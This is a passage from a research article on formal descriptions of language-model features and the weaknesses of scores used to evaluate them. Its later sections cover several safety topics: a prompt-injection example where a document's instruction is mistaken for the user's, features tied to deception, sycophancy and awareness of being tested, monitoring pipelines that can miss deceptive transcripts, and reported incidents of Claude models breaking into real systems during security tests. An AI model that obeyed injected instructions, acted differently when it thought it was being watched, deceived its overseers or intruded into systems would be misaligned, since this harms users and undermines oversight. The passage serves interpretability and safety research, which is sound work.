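$$\mathbf{p}(c) = (\cos \omega c,\; \sin \omega c)$$

and take a feature whose direction is $\mathbf{p}(40)$. Its value is the dot product $\cos \omega(c-40)$, which is largest at 40 characters and falls off on both sides. If $\omega$ is 2 degrees per character and the threshold is $\cos 20^\circ \approx 0.94$, the feature fires from 31 to 49 characters. Further features with directions $\mathbf{p}(50)$, $\mathbf{p}(60)$ and so on would cover the other counts, with some overlap. These numbers are invented, and the real curve is not a plain circle.

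Each such feature is a very simple regular condition. An automaton that detects 31 to 49 characters since the last line break needs 51 states, one for each count from 0 to 49 and one for anything longer. The condition is also star-free because it depends only on the last 50 characters.

A list of ranges, one per feature, would thus describe every feature correctly, but it would leave out that the features lie in order along one curve and together represent a number. A weighted automaton with three states captures this for the circle. It keeps the vector $(x, y, 1)$, rotates the first two coordinates by $\omega$ at each character, and returns to $(1, 0, 1)$ at each line break. The features are then different thresholded readings of the same vector.

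The model must also estimate the distance to the end of the line, and Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that "twist" the curves to do this. In the circle picture, a head can rotate the point for the current count $c$ by a fixed angle equivalent to $\delta$ characters, then take the dot product with the point for the line width $w$. The result, $\cos \omega(c+\delta-w)$, is largest when the line has exactly $\delta$ characters left, whatever its width. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the line should break from those where it shouldn't. An ordinary feature with a threshold can therefore represent the decision to break the line. Interventions on the activations supported this account.

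Checking that the current line is as long as the previous one is harder than checking that a count falls within a range. If lines can have any length, no finite automaton can do it, because it would have to store the length of the previous line. An automaton with a stack can compare the two lengths, so the condition is context-free. If lines have at most 150 characters, a finite automaton only has to store one length and one running count, which takes roughly $150^2 = 22{,}500$ states.

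The evidence favours the bounded version. On a closed curve such as the circle, different counts would eventually share a point, and on any curve of limited size, distant counts would crowd together. The count is also inexact. Gurnee and colleagues constructed character sequences that disrupt it, which they compare with visual illusions.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests a character-count curve over a longer range, from 20 to 300 characters, and reports that the measured alignment fell sharply, to an $R^2$ of 0.18 in the base model. A version trained towards an idealised helix reached 0.34 but misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters. A version trained directly on breaking lines reached only 0.19 but misplaced them by 4.6 characters. A low score may just mean that the counts follow some other curve. But a model evidently does not need a tidy representation of every count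 up to 300 to place line breaks fairly well, so ordinary line breaking gives little reason to expect a counter without a limit.

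## How well structured descriptions fit real features

Tracing one circuit takes a lot of work, and a sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, so researchers generate most feature descriptions automatically. Usually a language model reads some texts that activate a feature and writes an English sentence about them. Some methods instead use a fixed notation with a grammar, so researchers can work out which conditions it can express and then check how well its descriptions fit the features.

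### Automata and token patterns

The approach is older than research on transformer features. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) turned trained recurrent networks into finite automata using $L^*$, a learning algorithm that relies on two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string on which it fails.

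Nobody can test every string, so the method approximates the second kind of query. It sorts the network's state vectors into finitely many regions, treats the regions as the states of a second automaton, and looks for a string that this automaton and the proposed one classify differently. Running the network on that string shows which automaton is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits a region in two and continues.

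The method took under two seconds to recover the correct automaton for each of seven small regular languages that researchers use as benchmarks. The team also tried it on networks trained to recognise a non-regular language, balanced round brackets mixed with letters, using training strings nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton the method proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The automata reached depth eight within the 400-second time limit. A method that can only produce automata therefore describes a counter as a series of bounded approximations, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the series would continue.

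When the team searched random strings for counterexamples instead, the automata reached only depths two and three. The targeted search also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, even though that network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings.

The method needs a single state vector that summarises the text so far. A transformer has no such vector, because attention reads the vectors of all earlier tokens, so later work on transformers looked for patterns of tokens. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, described all 18,432 feed-forward neurons of a six-layer transformer in this way:

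1. Take a text that activates the neuron strongly and keep only as many tokens before the activating token as the neuron needs to reach half its original activation.
2. Replace each remaining token with padding to see which ones matter, and mark the others as "ignore".
3. Replace the important tokens with likely substitutes from a small language model, and keep the versions that still activate the neuron.
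4. Merge all the patterns into a tree that starts at the activating token and goes backwards through the text.

An "ignore" mark stands for exactly one token, so every pattern has a fixed length and the tree checks only a limited number of recent tokens. For example, one neuron responds to the phrase "category: reptiles" when "idae", a common ending of animal family names, occurs earlier. Its tree fires only when "idae" is at a distance found in the tree's examples. The published drawings leave out the "ignore" marks, so a reader would conclude that "idae" can be any distance back, which is a condition in past-only temporal logic. The accuracy scores are for the tree, not the drawing.

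Precision, recall and F1 scores fall with depth. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, recall is the share of real activations that the description predicts, and F1 combines the two.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

For comparison, a list of activating tokens without context had an F1 of 0.53 in layer 0 and 0.27 in layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract concepts and needing longer contexts. They also found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, such as "ab" after an earlier "ab". To describe this neuron, a tree would have to list each pair of tokens separately, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs.

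In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a version of the same method on SAE features of GPT-2 small. They chose it because it took little enough compute to run on many texts, and acknowledged that it captures only very simple patterns. The fit varied widely, from a feature with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 to one with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. They also ran GPT-2 with the features' activations replaced by values predicted from the patterns. This preserved more of the model's predictions than knowing only pairs of adjacent tokens would.

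### Semantic regexes

Token patterns have to list every word separately, even if all the words are colours. Boggust and colleagues designed semantic regexes to avoid this. The language has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string: `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
- A lexeme matches any grammatical form of a word: `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "coloring".
- A field matches words or phrases with a related meaning: `[:field color:]` matches "blue".

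Expressions can follow one another, as in `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. A vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. A context restricts an expression to texts on some topic. For example, `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])` matches "four years" in a report of a trial but not in a sentence about living in California.

The team chose these elements by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that displays features of open models, and adding elements until the language could describe every feature they examined. None of the elements expresses negation, counting or nesting. This is weak evidence that features lack such conditions, because Neuronpedia illustrates a feature mainly with texts that activate it, and those texts don't reveal a condition such as "unless *twitter* occurs".

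### What a semantic regex can express

Boggust and colleagues do not place their language in a formal class, but its grammar determines one if the vague elements get exact definitions. The following derivation is not in their paper. Replace every lexeme and field with a finite list of words, and leave out contexts. An expression is then a phrase $w$, two expressions in sequence, a choice between two expressions, or an optional expression. Let $N(E)$ be the largest number of tokens that expression $E$ can match:

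$$N(w) = |w|, \qquad N(E_1E_2) = N(E_1)+N(E_2),$$
$$N(E_1 \text{ or } E_2) = \max(N(E_1), N(E_2)), \qquad N(E?) = N(E).$$

This number is always finite, because the language has no star and no way to use an expression inside itself. Each expression therefore matches a finite set $F$ of phrases. A feature cannot depend on later tokens, so it can recognise a complete phrase only at the phrase's last token. The feature language is then

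$$\emptyset^c F,$$

the set of texts that end in one of the phrases. It is star-free, and membership depends only on the last $N(E)$ tokens. With one-token words, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` checks the last three.

This class is much smaller than the regular languages. It does not contain "the last word is *then*, and *if* occurs somewhere before it". For any expression $E$, suppose two texts both end in *then* and share their last $N(E)$ tokens, but only one contains an *if*, somewhere before those tokens. $E$ matches both texts or neither, so it cannot capture the condition. The same argument excludes "some bracket is open", even if brackets never nest, since the bracket may have opened more than $N(E)$ tokens ago.

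Contexts and fields can go beyond this class because a language model determines what they match. In one of the team's examples, `[:field human rights legislation:]` matches a whole clause that calls on the authorities to protect human rights, which no word list would cover. A context can also contain any English phrase, so someone could write `@{:context more brackets opened than closed:}`, which exactly describes a condition that is not regular. But the meaning of that phrase depends on how the language model interprets it, so the formal grammar no longer limits what the description can express.

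In the team's tests, the judge received 32-token excerpts centred on the strongest activation. Each excerpt included only about 16 tokens before the activating token, though the feature might depend on something much earlier. It also included about 16 tokens after the activating token, which cannot affect the activation. These later tokens can mislead both the judge and the model that writes the descriptions. One example in the description-writing model's prompt describes activations on "the" in phrases such as "three times the rate", and the semantic regex includes the noun that comes next.

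### Comparison with English descriptions

Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from GPT-2 small and from two SAE collections for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. GPT-4o mini wrote and judged the descriptions. The team used six scores:

- **Detection** tests whether the judge accepts excerpts that activate the feature and rejects random ones.
- **Fuzzing** does the same for highlighted tokens within the excerpts.
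- **Responsiveness** and **purity** ask the judge to grade how well excerpts fit the description. Responsiveness measures how well the grades follow the strength of the activation, and purity how well they separate activating excerpts from others.
- **Clarity** reverses the task. A model writes texts that fit the description, and the score measures whether these activate the feature more than random texts do.
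- **Faithfulness** tests whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce text that fits the description.

The table compares the better of two English methods with semantic regexes.

| | GPT-2 small: English | Regex | Gemma, 16k: English | Regex | Gemma, 65k: English | Regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
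| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English descriptions, but the averages support this only for clarity. English is ahead on the other five scores in all three collections, by up to 19 points. The statistical test allowed semantic regexes to fall short of English by 5%. They passed on clarity in all three collections, but otherwise only on detection for GPT-2 and on responsiveness for the larger Gemma collection. Their purity is no better in a much larger sample, averaging 58% over nearly 26,000 results for the smaller Gemma collection on the project's results page.

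Compared with the other English method, semantic regexes scored much higher on clarity (for GPT-2, 0.68 against 0.45) but still lower on purity (0.66 against 0.71).

Semantic regexes may score lower because GPT-4o mini had to learn the notation from a short definition and four examples, and it misread some elements. But replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o hardly changed the gap. On 520 GPT-2 features, purity rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for semantic regexes and from 0.81 to 0.86 for English descriptions. Models trained on the notation might do better, though nobody has shown this.

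Semantic regexes have a clearer advantage in length and consistency. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better English method and 55 for the other. Across five descriptions per feature, generated from different samples of activating text, semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the shorter English descriptions and 0% for the longer ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference in consistency because it counts only exact matches, and two long sentences are rarely identical even if they mean the same thing. Exact matching is still the right measure for finding duplicate features by searching for equal descriptions.

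The team also asked 24 AI experts to write three phrases that should activate a feature and one similar phrase that should not. On 9 of 12 features, the experts separated activating from non-activating phrases at least as well with semantic regexes as with English descriptions. The English descriptions sometimes included irrelevant details. For example, one feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase signals anticipation, and a participant wrongly assumed that the feature would not fire on a sentence without this meaning. But the semantic regex `[:field days of the week:]` led participants to write single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only weakly because it responds to days of the week within full sentences. The team chose only features that both kinds of description fitted well, so the study tests how readable the notation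 is, not whether it can describe difficult features.

Across 1,000 features per layer, semantic regexes for later layers had more elements and used fields more often and lexemes less often. Boggust and colleagues take this as a sign that features become more complex with depth. However, having more elements does not place a feature in a higher formal class, because every expression without contexts still checks a bounded window. The semantic regexes for some features were long lists of unrelated symbols, including brackets and arrows, in the context "syntax". The team attributes these lists to features that mix several concepts. A feature that tracks a structural condition, such as nesting depth, could produce a similar list, because it would be active on many different tokens inside a bracket.

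### Rules from attention weights

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived descriptions from the model's weights. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and used existing SAEs to describe the head's input vectors. They could then write each output feature in terms of input features.

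Let $f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)$ be the activation of input feature $k$ at position $i$. Apart from the part of each vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the output feature's activation at token $t$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\, v_k\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(\mathbf{x}_t)\, f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\, s_{q,k}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, and $a_{t,i}$ are the attention weights. The value score $v_k$ measures how much input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature. The attention score $s_{q,k}$ measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to a token with feature $k$. Both scores are constants computed from the weights, without any activating texts.

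Friedman and colleagues read three kinds of rule from this formula. In a skip-gram rule, $s_{q,k}$ is high and $v_k$ is positive, so the output feature fires at a token with $q$ if an earlier token had $k$. For example, one first-layer feature fires on "then" after an earlier "If". An absence rule involves a distractor, a feature $k'$ that attracts attention but has a negative value score and so suppresses the output feature. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" has occurred. In a counting rule, some features raise the output and others lower it, so the result depends on how often each occurs.

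All three can be translated into logic. $P_k$ means that feature $k$ is active at this token, and $\#P_k$ is the number of tokens so far where feature $k$ is active.

| Rule | Formula | Class, if each $P$ is a condition on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | $P_q \wedge \Diamond P_k$ | regular, past-only |
| Absence | $P_q \wedge \Diamond P_k \wedge \neg\Diamond P_{k'}$ | regular, past-only |
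| Count above a fixed number | $P_q \wedge (\#P_k \ge 2)$ | regular, past-only |
| Comparison of counts | $P_q \wedge (\#P_k > \#P_{k'})$ | context-free, not regular; in C-RASP |

(A token can attend to itself, so $k$ may also be active at the current token.) In the first layer, most input features stand for single tokens. In later layers, $P_q$ and $P_k$ have their own feature languages, and the formulas nest. If those languages are past-only, so is any combination of skip-gram and absence rules. Unlike a semantic regex without contexts, these rules can describe a dependence at any distance, and they include negation.

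### Absence rules as comparisons

The formula for a feature's activation also shows that an absence rule is usually an approximation. Suppose that $m$ earlier tokens have feature $k$, that $n$ have the distractor $k'$, and that $r$ others have no effect on the output. Let $\alpha$, $\alpha'$ and 1 be their attention weights before normalisation, and let each active feature have an activation of 1. The output is then

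$$\frac{m\,\alpha\, v_k + n\,\alpha' v_{k'}}{m\,\alpha + n\,\alpha' + r},$$

and it exceeds a threshold $\tau \ge 0$ exactly when

$$m\,\alpha\,(v_k - \tau) > n\,\alpha'(\tau - v_{k'}) + r\,\tau .$$

This condition is a comparison of weighted counts, which C-RASP can express but a finite automaton in general cannot. With $\tau = 0$ and no distractor, it reduces to the skip-gram rule, $m \ge 1$. The condition matches the absence rule only if a single distractor outweighs all occurrences of $k$ in the text combined.

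In the web-address example, the value score of "://" is 0.119 and that of "twitter" is only −0.007, so "twitter" works mainly by drawing attention away from "://". If "twitter" receives six times as much attention as each "://" and other tokens receive almost none, adding one "twitter" to a text with one "://" lowers the output from 0.119 to about 0.011. A second "://" raises it to about 0.025. With a threshold of 0.02, the feature would be off in the first text and on in the second, although both contain "twitter". The factor of six and the threshold are invented, but the same thing happens with other numbers whenever the distractor does not outweigh all the keys together.

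### How well the rules fit

An output feature could depend on any of about 600 million pairs of input features. Friedman and colleagues reduced these to 10,000 candidates per output feature by taking the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They then ranked the candidates either by score alone or by how much each pair affected the activation on a small set of training texts. The resulting description is a list of skip-gram rules joined by "or", which predicts that the feature fires if any pair on the list occurs.

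Friedman and colleagues tested this on 100 features from each head. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, so a simple past-only formula often fits. The ranking based on training texts reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision. Part of the difference in precision may arise because a description that never predicted an activation was given a precision of 1. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted them less well. They suggest that the input features may be a poor basis for rules. Each rule also uses only one feature at each of its two tokens, whereas the attention score depends on all the features active there, including features for position.

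The paper gives different figures for how common absence rules are. Even in the first layer, they account for over a quarter of features according to the abstract, and over a third of skip-gram features according to the introduction. According to the results section, they account for the majority of skip-gram features. The appendix only plots the share for each layer, which grows with depth. These statements are compatible if "the majority" refers to all layers together.

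But these shares measure how often the weights make suppression possible, not how often it occurs. For each output feature, the team took the pair with the highest scores and checked whether any other input feature attracted more attention and had a negative value score. There are 24,576 candidates, and a value score as small as −0.007 is enough to count. In actual text, 5% to 25% of the examples containing the skip-gram also contained the distractor, and the average activation was lower in those examples.

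Friedman and colleagues also tested the effect directly in the first layer. They put one to four copies of a word that triggers the distractor in front of texts that contained the skip-gram. The activation fell further with each copy, as the weighted comparison predicts. Under a strict absence rule, one copy would have the same effect as four. Any added word takes up some attention, so adding neutral words might have caused part of the same drop.

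The evidence for counting rules consists of a few examples. One first-layer feature tends to activate more strongly when the word "games" occurs several times. This fits two conditions. If the attention head attends only to "games" and to the first token of the text, the feature passes a threshold once the word has occurred a fixed number of times, which is a regular condition. If the head also attends to the other tokens, the feature depends on the share of "games" in the text, which is not a regular condition. The team trained its SAEs and tested its rules on sequences of 64 tokens, where both conditions can give the same results.

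### What the scores can detect

A test can show that one description is better than another only if it includes texts on which the two differ. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys how researchers score descriptions. In the most common method, a language model uses the description to predict the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. When OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. Other methods use yes-or-no predictions for each excerpt, interventions on the feature, comparisons with a known concept, or human judgments.

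Most tests use texts that activate the feature, often its strongest examples, and random texts as negatives. This makes it hard to notice when a description is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score, although it is wrong about every other use of the word.

For example, suppose that 1% of random excerpts contain "stop", and that one in ten uses of the word follows "don't" or "can't". The judge accepts every activating excerpt and rejects 99% of the random ones. The detection score is the average of these two rates, 0.995. But in ordinary text, only one in ten of the excerpts that match the description would activate the feature.

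An absence rule missing from a description is even harder to detect this way. Texts with a distractor activate the feature weakly or not at all, so they are rare among the strongest examples. If 1% of random excerpts contain the skip-gram and 15% of those also contain the distractor, a set of 50 random excerpts has a 93% chance of including none with both. Descriptions with and without the absence rule would usually get the same score. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision for this reason.

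Clarity can reveal a description that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. A model asked for texts about "stop", for example, will also write about bus stops, which do not activate the neuron. But suppose a feature fires whenever a bracket is open, and the description reads "a bracket opened within the last ten tokens and is still open". Every text that fits the description activates the feature, so clarity is perfect. Detection can reveal the error if an activating excerpt shows a bracket that opened 12 tokens earlier. But a judge given only 16 earlier tokens gives the same answers for a limit of 16 tokens as for no limit. These tests therefore cannot distinguish a bounded window from a condition that holds at any distance, which is the difference between a semantic regex without contexts and a skip-gram rule.

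The scores provide almost no evidence about whether a feature is regular, because a 32-token excerpt has little room for deep nesting or large counts. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether language models that write descriptions tend to describe simple concepts, such as city names, and miss relations such as subject-verb agreement. High scores would not rule this out, because random excerpts rarely include sentences where the simple and relational descriptions lead to different predictions.

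*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates descriptions without using texts that activate the feature. It inserts the feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it. Such a description could mention a condition that the strongest examples do not show, but researchers would still need suitable texts to check it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests how the scores used to evaluate descriptions change when correct labels are missing or extra ones are present. A score that barely changes in either case cannot identify descriptions with that kind of error.

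A better test uses texts on which the competing descriptions disagree. For brackets in recurrent networks, searching for such strings raised the depth of the extracted automata from two or three to eight. For transformer features, researchers can write these texts themselves, for example by moving an opening bracket 50 tokens back, lengthening a nested list, or repeating a distractor and its key in different proportions.

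## What a description language that is too weak hides

A description that leaves out part of a feature's condition can still score well if few test texts depend on the missing part. To measure how large the hidden errors can be, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose English descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test, which few neurons did. They treated each description as a set of strings. They had a language model write sentences with words that fit the description and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for words that made the neuron fire and checked whether those words fit the description.

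Across these 300 neurons, the descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. Roughly a third of the words that fit a description failed to activate the neuron, and half of the activations were on words that did not fit. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Descriptions that scored higher in OpenAI's test did not tend to fit better.

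These error rates may not apply to SAE features and newer models, because single neurons often respond to mixtures of things and GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in 2023. But the reason the scores didn't reflect the errors still applies. OpenAI's test used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. As with the neuron for "stop", the test can reveal that a description is too broad only if a random excerpt fits the description without activating the neuron. If one excerpt in a thousand is like that, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including one.

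### Errors that leave the score high

One common error is to mistake a special case for the whole condition. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site asked what a song means. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a coat or a briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear description that was wrong for the other two. The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

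Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in activation space and 14% of random sentence sets. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything in particular. In terms of sets, a description $A$ is perfect on the test texts $D$ whenever

$$L \cap D = A \cap D,$$

where $L$ is the feature language. The equation leaves open what happens outside $D$. A more expressive description language would not have prevented this error, because the describer never saw the other texts.

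Recent descriptions also err by being too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses an SAE feature that an earlier method described as "third-person singular verbs". The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the earlier description did not activate it. *SAGE* (2025) points out that when a feature has several triggers, describing it in a single pass often misses some of them. Its method has a language model propose several descriptions, test them on the feature and revise them.

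Rules that require something to be absent, such as a distractor, are harder to find. Every text that activates a feature for "A and not B" also fits the description "A", so collecting more activating texts doesn't help distinguish the two. The descriptions differ only on texts that satisfy both A and B, where the feature is inactive, and random samples rarely include such texts.

The test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) could help. It includes 50 random inactive excerpts and up to 50 more inactive excerpts in which another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. The second group is useful if the dictionary has a separate feature for the exception, as it did for Arabic script and the prefix *al-*. If no similar feature covers the exception, the test would include it only by chance.

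A feature that compares counts can look like one that detects a keyword. Suppose a flattery feature fires when a text contains more words of praise than words of criticism. The excerpts that activate it most strongly are full of praise, so the description "words of praise" fits all of them. The two conditions agree on any excerpt that contains at most one such word in total. They differ on a review with two words of praise and five of criticism, which contains praise but doesn't activate the feature. Anyone relying on the keyword description would see that the feature was inactive and wrongly conclude that the review contained no praise.

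Yes-or-no descriptions also hide changes in activation strength. If a feature's average activation rises from 0.2 to 0.45 during training and the threshold is 0.5, the feature may rarely fire before or after the rise, even though its average has more than doubled. Scores that use activation size avoid part of this problem, but Feldhus and Kopf note that OpenAI's method loses some detail by converting activations to a 0–10 scale.

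### An instruction inside quoted text

Such an error could matter when an AI assistant reads documents for its user. A document may contain an instruction such as "forward this file", which the assistant should not treat as the user's. Suppose one of the assistant's features fires on instructions inside quoted text, at any level of quotation, but not on instructions from the user. If `<` marks the start of a quotation and `>` marks the end, the feature fires on an instruction when more `<` than `>` come before it.

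If the description language cannot express nesting, its best description is a one-level rule that treats the instruction as quoted if the most recent mark is `<` and as coming from the user otherwise.

| Text | Quotations still open | True source | Source under the one-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instruction` | 0 | user | user |
| `< ... instruction` | 1 | quoted text | quoted text |
| `< ... > ... instruction` | 0 | user | user |
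| `< ... < ... > ... instruction` | 1 | quoted text | user |

In the last row, a report quotes an email and then gives an instruction. The end of the email closes only the inner quotation, so the instruction is still part of the report, but the rule attributes it to the user.

Take 1,000 test texts, half with a quoted instruction and half with one from the user. In 3% of them, or 30 texts, quotations nest as in the last row, and in the other 970 they nest at most one level deep. The description is right about the 970 and wrong about the 30:

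$$\text{score} = \frac{970}{1000} = 97\%, \qquad \text{error rate on the nested texts} = \frac{30}{30} = 100\%.$$

All 30 errors are of the more dangerous kind, because they give a document's instruction the user's authority. Other common scores look just as good, with 100% precision, 94% recall (470 out of 500), and a correlation of 0.94 between the description's predictions and the feature. If the instruction came before the end of the inner quotation in half of the nested texts, the overall score would rise to 98.5% and the error rate on nested texts would fall to 50%.

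A small test would probably miss the problem. Only 6% of the texts that activate the feature contain nested quotations, so a random sample of five has a 73% chance ($0.94^5$) of including none. Longer quotations make the problem even harder to detect, because a short excerpt may leave out the mark that opened the outer quotation.

Adding a second level to the description corrects some errors but leaves those on more deeply nested texts. Suppose that 27 of the 30 texts nest two levels deep and the other three go down to three levels and come back up to one. A two-level rule then scores 99.7% but is wrong about all three. The score also depends on where the texts come from. If the assistant handles email threads and 30% of texts are nested like the last row, the one-level rule is right only 70% of the time. A single comparison of two counts describes the feature at any depth.

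The network can also be wrong. Suppose the feature follows the one-level rule, just as the list-depth circuit tracks an average instead of the true depth. The English description "the instruction is inside quoted text" then scores 97%. A reader would probably attribute the other 3% to noise and miss that the model treats 30 quoted instructions as the user's. To find the flaw, researchers need test texts on which the two rules disagree and a notation that can state both rules precisely.

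### Features for deception, flattery and tests

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), including one labelled "sycophantic praise". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of such features, notes that the team regarded automatic descriptions only as hypotheses about what features represent. Anthropic has since used features to examine models before release.

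The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* from 2025. The company trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features whose average activation had risen during the later stages of training. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features that rose most had to do with fake or fictional content. Anthropic interpreted them from texts that activate them and from the output tokens they promote. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people replaced some of them, including these:

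| Label | Texts that activate the feature | Output tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | false statements, made-up terms | "fake", "fraud", "suspicious" |
| Machine-generated text | synthetic, boilerplate or nonsensical text | "lorem" |
| Rationalism and AI safety | texts about the rationalist movement and AI safety | "AI", "Reddit" |

None of these labels mentions being tested. Anthropic connected the features to awareness of being tested because of where they fired and what happened when researchers suppressed them. In 100 scenarios, the unmodified model remarked over 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of these features, or other directions related to tests and fiction, made such remarks less common. Suppressing some directions also raised the rate of misbehaviour, to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random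 features had a smaller effect on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour.

Anthropic also tested whether the features predict behaviour without any intervention. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features predicted behaviour only weakly among responses that did not mention a test.

These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but they do not test the labels in detail. Suppressing a feature subtracts its decoder direction from the activations, while the encoder determines which texts make the feature fire, so the result would be the same if the label "fake or suspicious content" were too broad or left out an exception. The analysis also compared average activations, which preserved gradual changes that a yes-or-no description might have hidden.

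Wrong labels matter more when researchers search for a concept and do not find it, because the search depends on the labels. The comparison found no features related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that this does not rule out strategic deception. If the strongest examples of a feature for concealment all came from office correspondence, its automatic label might be "business email", and the search would miss it. Another automatic label in the card is "Prompt injection attempts", for a feature that rose on one set of scenarios. The label does not specify whether the feature tracks who gave an instruction or responds to phrases common in such attacks.

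In 2026, Anthropic reported using SAE features and other interpretability tools to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes tests of that model using features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, another summary in the set, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. Reading the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but not deceptive transcripts on which the feature stayed low. If the percentile is recalculated for each new sample, the share of flagged transcripts stays the same even if the behaviour becomes more common.

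*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared activations under instructions to be truthful and to deceive. A few SAE features were high under one kind and low under the other, and the paper calls them "deception-associated features". But a feature that only detects the instruction's wording could produce the same contrast. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), adjusting features with deception-related labels did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game, which suggests that the labels were inaccurate or that the dictionary did not capture the mechanism.

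### Descriptions in free text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one activation vector at a time. One network turns the vector into a passage of English, and a second network tries to reconstruct the vector from the passage alone. In evaluation transcripts where the model almost never mentioned being tested, the passages indicated that it was aware of the test. They indicated this awareness in fewer than 1% of the real conversations that Anthropic checked.

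Reconstruction is a stricter test than predicting whether a feature fires, because the passage must contain enough information to recover a whole vector. But a human reader may still interpret the passage differently from how the second network uses it. Reconstruction also doesn't show which other texts would produce the same passage, which researchers need to know to state a feature's condition.

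In September 2026, Anthropic used this method to investigate incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The passages can contain information that isn't in the activations, so Anthropic also used a second tool that scores how similar an activation is to the average activation before a given word. It treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence. The results for Claude Mythos 5 weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

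Single words form a very weak description language. A high score for "simulation" could mean that the model represents its surroundings as simulated, that it represents them as possibly real, or that it is processing someone else's claim about a simulation. A single word cannot distinguish these readings because it cannot express negation or who holds the belief. The passages can express both, so in such cases the second tool can confirm a passage's topic but not its claim.

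### The case against caring about formal class

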